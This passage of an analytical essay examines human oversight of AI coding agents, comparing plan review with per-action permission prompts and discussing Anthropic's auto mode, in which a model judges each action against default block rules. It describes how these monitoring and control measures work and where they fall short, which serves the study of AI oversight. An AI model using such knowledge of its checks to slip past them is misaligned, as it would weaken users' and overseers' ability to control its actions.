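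Reviewing plans looks more promising than approving individual commands. A developer usually sees a plan before the work starts, and it concerns what she wants, which she knows better than the software does. A permission prompt interrupts her work for approval of a technical command, perhaps after many similar prompts that day. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people read and judge them, which fits the finding that people make most of the planning decisions.

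But a rejected plan isn't necessarily flawed, because the developer may have changed her mind or thought of an improvement. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people didn't recognise flawed plans, though they were unfamiliar with the system. A fair test would plant serious mistakes in plans for developers' own projects and count how many the developers caught.

People also have limited time to supervise agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have started building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly depend on software to identify what they should check.

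Auto mode also transfers some control from the user to the company. Anthropic supplies the model that judges each action and more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can change these rules, and employers can configure or disable auto mode for their staff. But if a user has written a broad rule allowing certain commands, auto mode suspends it until she leaves auto mode, so that the model can check those commands. This may well make her safer, and it may protect other people whose data she could damage, but it is a different kind of control from the one Shneiderman wanted.

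Developers set an agent's autonomy through design decisions, as Feng and colleagues put it, and the default is a particularly powerful one because many people never change it. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the old default pushed new users towards approving each action. The new default pushes them away from it, so if most new users now stay in auto mode, that will be little evidence that they trust the agent more than users did a year earlier. People who change a default reveal more about what they want. Before August, many developers changed it to avoid prompts, and it would be useful to know how many have since turned prompts back on.

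Anthropic also argued in its February study that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment supports this, although Anthropic would benefit from avoiding the requirement. The experiment is not evidence against rules that require a way to stop the agent or undo its work, and Anthropic says that people must be able to intervene.

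On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. All the supporting figures come from Claude Code, whose users can often restore an earlier version of their work. In other apps, a mistake may result in a message that someone else has already read. The check looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions. It might well have approved the email that the Virginia Tech students regretted delegating to OpenClaw, because they had asked the agent to send it.
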